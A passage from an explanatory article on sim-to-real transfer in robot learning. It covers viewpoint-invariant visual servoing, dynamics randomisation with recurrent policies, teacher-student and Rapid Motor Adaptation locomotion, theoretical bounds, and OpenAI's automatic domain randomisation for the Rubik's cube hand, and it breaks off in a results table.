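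Realism has also become more useful than it was in the drone experiment. In *RoboRender*, Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026) used a video-generation model to turn simulated recordings into lifelike video. Policies trained on this video succeeded in 71% of attempts on real robots, about 3.6 times the rate for conventional randomisation of textures and lighting. The realistic scan that did worse than random textures in 2016 always looked the same, but this method can also vary the scene. When the team generated several videos of each simulated movement, with different materials and backgrounds, success at opening a fridge and a drawer rose by as much as 65 percentage points.

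Another option is to make the simulation look like the real workplace. He and Xu describe SplatSim, which builds its simulated images from reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained in SplatSim succeeded in 86% of real attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

### Reaching for an object from an unknown viewpoint

Sadeghi, Toshev and colleagues (2018), in *Sim2Real Viewpoint Invariant Visual Servoing by Recurrent Control*, addressed the large changes of viewpoint that Tobin and colleagues had avoided. Their paper is the first of the two robotics results that Devailly and colleagues cite for their traffic experiment. The policy controls a robot arm at a table with one or more objects on it. It receives a small picture of one object and has to move the gripper to that object. Its only view of the scene comes from a single camera that might be anywhere around the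 table, and it is not given the camera's position.

The difficulty lies in the link between commands and what the camera shows. Engineers describe this link with a matrix called the Jacobian, J. For a small movement a of the gripper, the shift in the image is approximately

Δu = J·a

Suppose a command moves the gripper 5 cm along the robot's own x-axis. A camera behind the robot might show the gripper moving right, while a camera facing the robot would show it moving left. If the object appears to the right of the gripper, the correct command in one case is the opposite of the correct command in the other. Conventional visual servoing, which means steering a robot by camera, gets J from calibration or estimates it from known features of the scene. Sadeghi and colleagues gave their policy neither calibration nor known features. They argue that a single image is generally not enough to determine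 the correct movement. But if the policy moves the arm and remembers both the command and the earlier image, it can use the new image to work out what the command did and correct its next one.

### The network and its memory

The policy therefore needs a memory. Sadeghi and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them each time. At step t the policy computes

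(aₜ, hₜ) = π(oₜ, aₜ₋₁, q, hₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ is the camera image, q is the picture of the target object, aₜ₋₁ is the previous action and hₜ₋₁ is the memory. The output is a new action and an updated memory. Each action is a three-dimensional movement of the gripper, expressed in the robot's coordinates.

Separate visual networks reduce the camera image and the picture of the target to lists of numbers, and a small layer converts the previous action into 64 numbers. The LSTM, which has 512 units, receives all three lists. Because the previous action is an input, the LSTM can connect each command with the change that followed in the image.

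### Training on simulated demonstrations

All initial training took place in a physics simulator with a copy of the real arm, a seven-jointed Kuka IIWA. At the start of each trial, the program dropped up to three objects onto a table, chosen from 50 scanned plates, mugs, teapots and other dishes. It also randomised the camera position, the lighting and the textures of the objects, table and floor.

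Most of the training was supervised. The simulator knows the position y of the target and the position xₜ of the gripper, so it can calculate the correct direction at every step. Training minimised

Loss = Σₜ ‖(y − xₜ)/‖y − xₜ‖ − aₜ‖²

The fraction is an arrow of length 1 that points from the gripper to the target. If the target is 30 cm away along one axis and 40 cm along another, the correct action is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A policy that chose (1, 0, 0) would have a loss of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. The policy receives only the images, not y. The simulated demonstrations included random errors in the arm's movements, so the policy also learned to recover from positions off the direct path.

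A trained policy makes mistakes that may lead it to positions the demonstrations never reached. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore ran the trained policy in the simulator, labelled every position it reached with the correct direction, and trained it again. Researchers call this on-policy data because it comes from the policy's own attempts. The procedure works only where someone can state the correct action at every step. When a robot reaches across an open table, the correct action is to move in a straight line. There is no such formula for choosing the correct phase of a traffic signal, which is one reason Devailly and colleagues trained their controller by reinforcement learning.

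Reinforcement learning had a smaller part in the arm experiment. A second output of the network predicted an action's value, the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. The reward was 1 if the arm had reached the target and 0 otherwise. To obtain training targets, the program ran the policy several times from the same state and action and averaged the results. In use, the controller made 150 slightly altered copies of the movement proposed by the policy and picked one at random from the five with the highest predicted values. The predictions could therefore only refine the proposed movement. Sadeghi, Toshev and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Sim2Real View Invariant Visual Servoing by Recurrent Control*, an earlier version of the paper, that the work concerned adapting to viewpoints "rather than exploring pure reinforcement learning".

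### Results in simulation

To test the value of memory, Sadeghi and colleagues trained two similar policies with ordinary layers in place of the LSTM. One received the previous action as an input and the other did not. Every policy in the comparison used value prediction and had 300 trials of ten steps, with three unfamiliar objects on the table. The score was the final distance between the arm and the target.

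| Average final distance, in cm | New viewpoint, new textures | New viewpoint, familiar textures | Familiar viewpoint, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 11.3 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Memoryless, with previous action | 10.0 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Recurrent | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Memoryless, after one round of on-policy data | 10.2 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Recurrent, after one round of on-policy data | 6.9 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

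In the hardest setting, with a new viewpoint and new textures, the recurrent policy before on-policy training finished about 8 cm from the target, compared with about 11 cm for the basic memoryless policy and 16.9 cm for random movements. Adding the previous action to the memoryless policy's input closed only part of the gap between the two policies. Without the earlier image, the memoryless policy could not determine what effect that action had had.

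New textures barely affected the recurrent policy's performance, but new viewpoints made it considerably worse. This is consistent with a network being able to ignore appearance but having to infer the camera position. A second round of on-policy training widened the gap, cutting the distance from 3.1 to 2.7 cm for familiar viewpoints but raising it from 6.9 to 8.4 cm for new viewpoints with new textures. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the policy was becoming specialised to the viewpoints used in training.

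Value prediction shortened the final distance to the target in 14 of the 18 reported comparisons, usually by a few millimetres. Even the better policies were far from precise at new viewpoints. The open gripper is 7 cm wide, so an average miss of 6.9 cm leaves many targets where the gripper can't grasp them.

### Adapting the visual layers to real images

Before the final tests on the real arm, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the part of the network that processes images. They recorded 22 sequences of the arm making random movements and drew boxes around the objects in the first frame of each, 76 boxes in all. The objects stayed still during each sequence, so the same boxes also fit the later frames.

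Sadeghi et al. then trained the visual layers on a simpler task, predicting which squares of an 8 by 8 grid over the camera image contained the object in the target picture. They left the LSTM and the other control layers as they were after simulation. This training needed no record of correct arm movements, which would have taken a lot of work to label. It relied on the assumption that the visual gap was the main problem and that the simulated arm's response to commands matched the real arm's closely enough. That is reasonable for an arm that makes small movements through open space and doesn't need to push or grip anything.

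### Results on the real arm

Sadeghi and colleagues compared the adapted controller with the simulation-only version on the same 42 arrangements of objects and camera, which covered 18 viewpoints. The test objects were plush toys and dishes that had not appeared in the adaptation images. A trial counted as a success if the gripper touched the correct object or came very close to it.

| Real trials | Simulation only | After visual adaptation |
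|---|---|---|
| One object, 18 trials: success | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| – touched or grasped | 55.6% | 61.1% |
| – came close | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two objects, 24 trials: success | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| – touched or grasped | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| – came close | 20.8% | 45.8% |

With one object, adaptation raised successes from 16 to 17, a difference too small to mean much. With two objects, successes rose from 13 to 17. All of that gain came from near approaches, which rose from 5 to 11, while touches and grasps fell from 8 to 6. The simulation-only controller tended to confuse objects of similar colour, and the adapted one could tell them apart. Adaptation seems to have helped the arm choose the right object without making its movements more accurate, as one would expect from a change to the visual layers alone.

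The best result was therefore not zero-shot transfer. The Manhattan traffic test was zero-shot, so it is better compared with the controller trained only in simulation, which also transferred zero-shot. That controller was reliable with one object on the table but succeeded only slightly more than half the time with two.

It is uncertain how much the memory and the random textures each contributed to the results on the real arm, because Sadeghi and colleagues did not test a memoryless policy on it, or one trained without random textures. Some recordings of the real arm suggest that the memory worked as intended. In one, the arm first moved right, away from the target, then reversed and reached it.

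### Unknown cameras since 2018

Later projects still combine randomised simulation with a little real data. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) trained a navigation network on 45,225 simulated images and adapted it with 4,556 real ones. It classified almost 91% of real test images correctly, well above the accuracy of networks trained on either kind of image alone.

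Many roboticists now avoid the problem of not knowing the camera's position. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, but the researchers first measured the real camera's position and then varied the simulated camera's position only slightly around it.

Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, found that policies that aren't given the camera's position often infer it from a fixed background, and fail when the background or the camera moves.

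Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, let the camera move but give the policy its position. Their method uses that position and a depth measurement to calculate where each part of the image lies relative to the robot. In a simulated task, the policy opened a cabinet 64% as far as an expert program did when the camera position was random, and 69% as far when it was fixed. A policy that received the camera's position as a separate input reached 40% with random positions. The method also worked without further training on a real arm, which opened microwave doors using randomly placed cameras. It still needs a calibrated camera and accurate depth readings, and in simulation its performance fell as the depth readings became noisier.

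## Randomising the physics and giving the policy a memory

The right action often depends on the physics, so a policy cannot learn to ignore physics as it can the colour of a wall. A heavy box, for example, needs a harder push than a light one. A policy trained on boxes of varied weight can settle on one push that works tolerably for all of them, or it can work out how heavy each box is and push accordingly.

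Both kinds of policy come from the same training objective. An engineer chooses a probability distribution p over the simulator's physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction and delays. The training program usually draws new values at the start of each episode, and it looks for the policy with the highest average return:

π* = argmax E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Here J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in the simulator with parameters ξ. Because the objective is an average, training may produce a policy that performs poorly for some parameter values in exchange for performing better for others.

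### A worked example

Suppose an action g has the effect kg, where k is an unknown property of the machine, such as the strength of a motor. The target effect is 1 and the loss is (1 − kg)². An engineer who assumes k = 1 trains a policy that chooses g = 1. If the real k is 1.6, the action overshoots and the loss is 0.36.

Now suppose that training draws k uniformly from the range 0.5 to 2. The average loss is

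E[(1 − kg)²] = 1 − 2g·E[k] + g²·E[k²]

which is smallest at g = E[k]/E[k²] = 1.25/1.75 ≈ 0.714. With this action, the loss at k = 1.6 is only about 0.02. The policy is robust, but it pays for this at k = 1, where it loses 0.08 and the specialised policy loses nothing.

Training also settles on a smaller action than the 0.8 that would be perfect for a machine with the average k of 1.25, because the same error in g does more damage when the motor is strong.

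A badly chosen range can be worse than no randomisation. If k varies only from 0.5 to 1, the best action is g ≈ 1.29, and the loss at k = 1.6 rises to 1.12, three times the loss without randomisation. If k varies from 0.1 to 5, the policy becomes so cautious that it chooses g ≈ 0.30, and its loss is 0.27 at k = 1.6 and 0.49 at k = 1. Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum policies were mediocre for the same reason when the ranges covered every plausible pendulum.

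A policy with a memory can avoid this compromise after its first attempt. Suppose its first action is g = 0.714 and the effect is 1.143. Dividing the effect by the action gives k = 1.6, so its next action is 1/1.6 = 0.625, which hits the target exactly. Over 100 attempts at k = 1, the memoryless policy would lose about 8 in total, while the policy with a memory would lose 0.08 on the first attempt and nothing afterwards.

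On a real machine, sensor noise may mean that one trial is not enough to infer k, and k may change while the machine is running. The trial may also do damage if it knocks something over. If the simulator wrongly assumed that the effect is proportional to g, the inferred k may give the wrong next action.

### Pushing a puck with a robot arm

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) compared policies with and without memory on a real arm. The seven-jointed arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a random point on a table. The policies received the positions and speeds of the joints and the puck, not camera images.

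The researchers randomised 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. The sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The researchers did little to calibrate the simulator, and when they sent the same commands to the real and simulated arms, the joints followed clearly different paths.

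They trained one recurrent policy, which used an LSTM, and three memoryless policies. One of the memoryless policies also received the last eight states and actions as inputs. In simulation, they tested every policy with randomised physics.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Memoryless with recent history, randomised | 87% | 70% | 20 |
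| Memoryless, randomised | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, not randomised | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly mattered, since without it the arm failed every time. The evidence for memory is weaker. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 real-world trials and the memoryless one in 8 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance. In simulation, where Peng and colleagues trained four policies of each type, the recurrent ones learned faster and reached a higher success rate.

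Further tests on the arm showed which parameters needed to vary during training. The success rate fell to 29% when the time between actions was fixed and to 25% without sensor noise. It was 48% when the puck's friction was fixed and 64% when the masses of the arm's parts were fixed. The timing result agrees with Tan and colleagues' findings on latency.

The researchers also taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which reduced its friction and made its contact with the table irregular. The simulator contained nothing like the packet, but the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

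### A case where wide ranges failed

Peng and colleagues' very wide ranges did no obvious harm. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) reports the opposite experience with a cart-pole, a motorised cart that must swing a hanging pole upright. Xu and Tran's first swing-up controller, trained without randomisation, reversed the motor so violently that it broke the cart's plastic wheels in under two seconds. They then smoothed the commands and trained several new controllers with different randomisation ranges.

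Only one of these controllers swung the real pole up. It was trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5%. Controllers trained with four or more parameters varied by up to 10% failed on the hardware, as did those trained without randomisation.

Xu and Tran changed the choice of parameters, the ranges and the training schedule together, so the experiment does not show which change produced the result. But the result fits the worked example. Their policies received only the current state, with no record of earlier ones, and their laboratory equipment stayed close to its measured values. Wider ranges therefore required a compromise that was unnecessary on the real machine.

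### Teacher-student training

A policy with a memory has to learn both how to infer the physics and how to act on it, and reinforcement learning may not work for learning both at once. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, using ANYmal, the four-legged robot from the earlier motor experiments. When they trained a policy with a memory directly on rough simulated ground, it failed to learn to balance and walk, so they split the training into two stages.

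In the first stage, reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy that receives information available only in the simulator, including the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any push on the body. The teacher needs no memory because it receives this information directly and doesn't have to infer it from past observations.

In the second stage, a student policy learns to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors, which measure its joints and the movement of its body. It receives a record of the last two seconds. Training minimises

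Loss = ‖ā − a‖² + ‖l̄ − l‖²

where ā is the teacher's action and a is the student's. The teacher's network condenses the hidden information into a list of numbers l̄, and the student has to produce a matching list l from its record. The student learns from on-policy data, as in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, with the teacher supplying the correct answers. Only the student runs on the real robot.

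The simulated ground consisted of rigid hills, steps and stairs, and the training program adjusted their difficulty to the policy's progress. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water with no further training. The learned controller never failed in a forest where a conventional controller often did, and it averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss, compared with 0.20 for the conventional one. It also controlled two robots without a failure through four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces.

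In another test, ANYmal carried a 10 kg load, almost a quarter of its total weight, although training had never included a load. It still climbed steps up to 13.4 cm high, while the conventional controller could not climb any.

These comparisons were with a conventional controller, so they do not isolate the effect of memory. Lee and colleagues tested that effect in simulation. Students with a two-second record climbed higher steps than students with a record of only a fiftieth of a second, and strayed 35.5% less from their course when pushed sideways. On even slopes, the length of the record made little difference. Memory helped most when a front leg had hit an obstacle that the back legs were about to reach.

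The robot could not see, so it had to touch each obstacle to detect it. Lee and colleagues point out that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, kept the teacher's control network for use on the real robot and trained a second network to supply the missing information. They called the method Rapid Motor Adaptation. In simulation, 17 numbers e describe the robot's load, the strength of its motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder μ condenses them into eight numbers z, and the base policy π uses z to choose an action:

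z = μ(e)  and  aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

where xₜ is the robot's state and aₜ₋₁ its previous action. On the real robot e is unknown, so an adaptation module φ estimates z from the last half second of states and actions:

ẑ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, aₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The module can estimate z because the same command moves a leg differently on oil, on sand or under a load. The simulator supplies the correct z for every recording, so the module can learn by supervised training. On the robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, while the base policy acts a hundred times a second.

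Estimating z is easier than estimating the physical parameters. Two sets of parameters can produce the same movement, as with the two poles in the BayesSim example, and the module doesn't have to distinguish between them if both require the same action.

In simulated tests with physics slightly outside the training ranges, Rapid Motor Adaptation succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A policy given the true z succeeded in 76.2%, and a memoryless policy trained on the same variations succeeded in 62.4%. A version that estimated the physical parameters directly succeeded in 56.5%.

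Kumar and colleagues then ran the policy on the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing, and walked down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator contained no stairs. With plastic wrapped round its feet, it crossed an oily sheet in 90% of trials. In one of these trials, two of the eight numbers in ẑ changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery.

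The robot could also carry its own weight, twice the heaviest load in training. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but stopped moving forward. Kumar and colleagues did not test the memoryless randomised policy on the robot because they wanted to avoid damaging it, so the evidence that their method beats plain randomisation comes from simulation. Most of the indoor tests had only five trials.

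The base policy learns with the exact z but has only an estimate of it when deployed. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a third stage, which trains the base policy further on the module's estimates. Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, then walked on foam, slippery surfaces and rough ground, and towed loads, without real-world training.

### Estimating the physics explicitly

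Kumar and colleagues' module learns to match a summary that the base policy already uses. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three other ways to train an estimator. The first estimator learned to predict the true physical parameters, the second learned to produce a summary that helped a separate network predict the next state, and the third learned to produce whatever summary improved the policy's return. In each case the policy received the estimate as an extra input. The baseline was a memoryless policy trained on the same randomised physics.

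On a simulated pendulum with unknown gravity, length and mass, the baseline scored −575 on average (higher is better). A policy given the true values scored −384, and the best estimator scored about the same, −382. Most estimators did slightly better with ten past steps than with thirty, probably because a policy that needs more past steps has to act on incomplete information for longer at the start.

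The team also tested the policies on a real arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. They used three table surfaces and four boxes, and trained three policies with each method.

| Success on the real arm | Unknown mass and friction | Unknown centre of mass as well |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless baseline | 69% | 32% |
| Estimator trained on true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Estimator trained to predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
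| Estimator trained on the policy's return | 78% | 31% |

Iannotta and colleagues' conclusion that estimates helped in every setting holds only for the best method in each. When the centre of mass also varied, the estimator trained on the true parameters earned less reward than the baseline (−570 against −541), though its success rate was almost the same. The estimator trained on the policy's return had a low average partly because one of its three training runs failed even in simulation.

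Predicting the true parameters had also done worse than plain randomisation in Kumar and colleagues' simulated tests, probably because the training penalises errors in every parameter, including those that barely affect the task. Both experiments used a memoryless policy as the randomised baseline, so neither shows that a separate estimator is better than a recurrent policy like Peng and colleagues'.

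### What theory proves

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on how far a policy trained with randomisation can fall short of the best policy for the real system. They measured

shortfall = J_real(best policy) − J_real(randomised policy)

Here, the sim-to-real gap means this shortfall in return. It differs from the performance gap because both returns come from the real system. An episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so the shortfall cannot exceed H.

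The basic theorem concerns a set of M simulators that training draws with equal probability. It rests on three main assumptions:

- One of the M simulators matches the real system exactly.
- In every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.
- Training finds the best possible policy for the whole set, and that policy can use its full history.

Under these assumptions the shortfall is at most of the order of

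D·√(M³·H·log(MH))

This grows more slowly than H, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero in long episodes. If an experiment can clearly distinguish any two of the simulators, the shortfall grows even more slowly, as a power of log H. Most of the shortfall comes early, while the policy is identifying the system. After that it acts almost perfectly, like the policy in the worked example that needed one trial. Without memory, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, because the policy may repeat the same error at every step.

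The proof bounds the trained policy's shortfall without analysing how that policy behaves. Suppose a policy could keep its shortfall to at most C in every simulator, for instance by experimenting until it had identified the simulator and then acting optimally. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls across the M simulators add up to at most MC. None of them can be negative, so the shortfall in the simulator that matches reality is at most MC. The rest of the proof designs such a policy and calculates C.

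Physical parameters usually vary over continuous ranges, where the chance of drawing the exact real values is zero. For this case Chen and colleagues add a smoothness assumption: the trained policy must earn similar returns in simulators close to the real system. The limit then has the form

shortfall ≤ B/P(ε) + L·ε

P(ε) is the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of the real one, and L measures how quickly the return changes with distance. B depends on the complexity of the simulators and grows roughly as √H. Widening the range more than necessary makes P(ε) smaller and the guarantee weaker. If the range excludes every simulator within ε of the real one, P(ε) is zero and there is no guarantee.

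### Assumptions that real robots break

Lee and colleagues did not simulate mud or snow during training, and Peng and colleagues did not simulate a packet of crisps. Their policies still coped with these in the real world, but the theorem cannot explain why, because it requires a simulator that matches reality.

Robots can also make mistakes they cannot undo, such as breaking a leg. A robot with a broken leg cannot get back to walking, so no finite D exists. Chen and colleagues prove that without a limit on D, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, even if the policy has a memory. The severe congestion in Devailly and colleagues' simulated network raises a similar problem.

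In practice, training doesn't reliably find the best policy. Lee and colleagues trained a policy directly, without a teacher, and it still could not walk even though it had a memory and trained on varied terrain. Teacher-student training makes a good policy easier to find, but it does not guarantee the best one.

The theorem also assumes that the policy observes the full state, that the physics stays fixed throughout an episode, and that there are finitely many states and actions. A walking robot violates all three assumptions because its sensors are noisy, it steps from grass onto gravel, and its joint angles vary continuously.

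Even where the assumptions hold, the limit can be too loose to be useful. With 1,000 simulators, M³ is a billion, so ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant factor, the limit falls below H only when an episode lasts more than a billion steps. Peng and colleagues' real trials lasted 200 steps. The theory explains why memory helps and why the range matters, but it cannot predict how well a particular robot will perform.

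### Fitting the ranges to recorded data

Engineers often have recordings from the real system before they train a policy, and they can use them to choose p. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, studied a method that chooses the distribution under which the recordings are most probable:

maximise Σᵢ log E[P(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

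Each recording i contains a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and the state sᵢ′ that followed. P is the probability of that next state in the simulator with parameters ξ. Unlike SimOpt, the method needs no new runs on the robot during training.

They proved that, as the number of recordings grows, the fitted distribution narrows to the true parameter values, in the sense that the probability of an error larger than any chosen size falls to zero. If the logarithm of the fitted probability also changes smoothly enough with p, the fit converges to the true values with probability one.

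The proof assumes that the real system is one of the possible simulators and that the recordings contain enough information to identify it. If they contain too little, the fit approaches the set of all parameter values that explain the data equally well. The proof also requires every recorded transition to be possible in the simulator, and the sideways slip in the trolley example would violate this requirement.

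Fickinger and colleagues also considered the case where no simulator setting reproduces the real system. The fitted distribution still approaches the one that best explains the recordings, but training with it may not produce the best policy. Their convergence theorems cover only the fitted distribution and do not bound how far the resulting policy can fall short. Once the distribution has narrowed to a single set of values, training no longer varies the fitted parameters, and the policy loses any protection that variation gave against effects missing from the simulator.

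## Widening the ranges automatically and OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) sets the ranges during training instead of fitting them to recordings. It begins with a single simulator and widens the range of each parameter as long as the policy keeps succeeding. OpenAI introduced ADR in 2019 with a robot hand that turns the faces of a Rubik's cube. This is the second of two robotics results that Devailly and colleagues cite for their traffic experiment. A year earlier, OpenAI had trained the hand to turn a plain block, using ranges that the researchers chose themselves.

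### Turning a block with manually chosen ranges

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 pairs of tendons. The policy had to turn a block lying on the hand's palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a random target orientation. Each success brought a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes.

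The simulator had structural errors, such as driving the joints directly, without most of the tendons' effects, and treating soft contacts as rigid. The researchers measured what they could and randomly varied the simulator's values around those measurements, with masses changing by up to 50% either way, friction by up to 30% and the size of the block by up to 5%. They also added effects that the simulator lacked, including delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block. They didn't give the policy readings from the hand's touch sensors because air pressure and temperature affect them in ways that are hard to simulate.

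The policy averaged 43.4 successes in simulation and 18.8 on the real hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. Training without any randomisation cut the real average to 1.1. Keeping the physics fixed or leaving out the added effects each cut it to 3.5. A memoryless policy averaged 4.7 on the real hand, but the team tested it at a different time, and repairs often changed how the hand behaved. With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took three years without it.

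The method also depended on the researchers thinking of the right things to vary. With a ball in place of the block, the hand managed only a few turns in a row, perhaps because they had not randomised the parameters that control rolling.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues recall in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) that choosing the ranges took months of adjusting the simulator, training a policy, trying it on the robot and adjusting again. Irpan (2019) notes in a commentary that OpenAI solved the cube with a simulated hand in two months, then needed a year to turn a block with the real hand and 14 more months to turn the faces of a real cube.

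### How ADR widens a range

ADR replaces the manual adjustments with a rule. Every randomised parameter has a lower and an upper bound, and the algorithm moves each bound separately:

1. Set both bounds of every parameter to the value measured on the real hand, so that training starts in a single simulator.
2. Pick a parameter at random and fix it at one of its two bounds. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
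3. Run the policy in the resulting simulator, count its successes, and store the count with earlier results for the same bound.
4. Once a bound has 240 results, average them. If the average is at least 20 successes, move the bound outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or lower, move the bound inwards by 0.02. Then clear the results and repeat from step 2.

About half of the episodes test a bound in this way. In the rest, the program draws every parameter from its range. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.

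The step of 0.02 is in scaled units. A parameter value of λ multiplies the cube's normal size by e^(0.15λ), so one step changes the size by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the size varied from 4.9 to 6.6 cm around a normal 5.7 cm, so each bound was about 50 steps from its starting point. At 240 results per step, moving each bound that far took at least 12,000 test episodes.

After the first step, ADR does not use the real hand. SimOpt moves its distribution towards real recordings, but ADR widens each range as far as the policy can handle, whether or not the values are plausible. Gravity, for instance, came to vary between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, although it is close to 9.8 everywhere on Earth.

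Akkaya and colleagues wanted such wide ranges because a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every simulator. If it has a memory, it may instead learn to work out how any given simulator behaves. This may be why wide ranges helped here but not in Xu and Tran's cart-pole experiment, where the policies had no memory.

ADR cannot widen the range of an effect that is missing from the simulator. To imitate such effects, the team mixed the policy's commands with those of a second network:

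a = (1 − α)·a_policy + α·a_random

The program gave the second network new random weights at the start of each episode, so its disturbances depended on the position of the hand and cube in a different way each time. It also applied forces to the pieces of the cube. ADR controlled the strength of both disturbances. In sim-to-sim tests, policies trained with this random network did better than policies trained with a network that had learned to make them fail. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the random network's disturbances.

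### Measuring how wide the ranges are

Akkaya and colleagues summarise the width of all the ranges in one number, the ADR entropy. With d parameters, lower bounds φᵢᴸ and upper bounds φᵢᴴ, it is

H = (1/d) Σᵢ ln(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

The entropy is measured in nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For two parameters with ranges 0.5 and 2 wide, the entropy is (ln 0.5 + ln 2)/2 = (−0.69 + 0.69)/2 = 0. Widening the narrower range from 0.5 to 1 raises the entropy to 0.35. Adding the same 0.5 to the wider range instead raises it to only 0.11, because the logarithm measures proportional growth.

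A negative entropy means that the typical range is less than one unit wide. Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, gives the geometric mean of the ranges' widths, so an increase of 0.7 in entropy means that the typical width has roughly doubled.

### The hand, the cube and the simulator

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, calculated the sequence of moves, and the 2019 policy carried them out one at a time. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The top face was much easier for the hand to turn than the others, so the hand flipped the cube whenever it had to turn a different one.

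Three cameras and a neural network estimated the cube's position and orientation, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. To measure how far each face had turned, the team rebuilt a commercial cube that had electronic sensors, improving the sensors' resolution from 90 degrees to about 5. In tests without these sensors, they used an ordinary cube and cut a corner off each centre sticker so that each face's rotation was visible to the cameras.

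OpenAI also improved the simulated hand. Its researchers sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, compared the joint movements, and added tendons and pulleys to the simulation to reproduce how two joints of a finger bend together. In a test on a simplified cube with only two moving faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. Calibrating the simulator therefore contributed a good deal to the project's result, which is best known for its use of randomisation.

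The simulated cube had 26 separate pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. With perfectly square pieces, it jammed whenever a face was slightly out of line, so the researchers bevelled the edges, as manufacturers do with real cubes. They matched its friction and other physical properties to a real cube only roughly and relied on ADR to handle the remaining differences.

Training the cube policy took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During that time the team kept changing the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the network. When they changed the network's structure, they trained the new network to imitate the old one so they wouldn't have to start again. Because the best policies came out of this long series of changes, the result is hard for another laboratory to reproduce and hard to attribute to any one change.

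### Randomised images for the cameras

The network that interpreted the camera images learned only from simulated ones. Without randomisation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With manually chosen randomisation of lighting, colours, materials and camera positions, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

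Most of the benefit came from randomising the images, and using ADR to choose the visual ranges added much less. ADR reduced the real-world orientation error from 7.8 to 7.5 degrees and the error in the angle of the top face from 15.9 to 13.8 degrees.

### Results with the block

Akkaya and colleagues first compared ADR with manual randomisation on the block task. They tested each policy in 500 simulated trials and ten real ones, each capped at 50 successes. The simulated trials used the manually chosen ranges from 2018, so only the manual policy had trained on the test conditions. The labels from "small" to "XXL" refer to the width of the ranges.

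| Policy | ADR entropy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, rerun in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Manual randomisation, retrained | −0.348 (upper limit) | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
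| ADR, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
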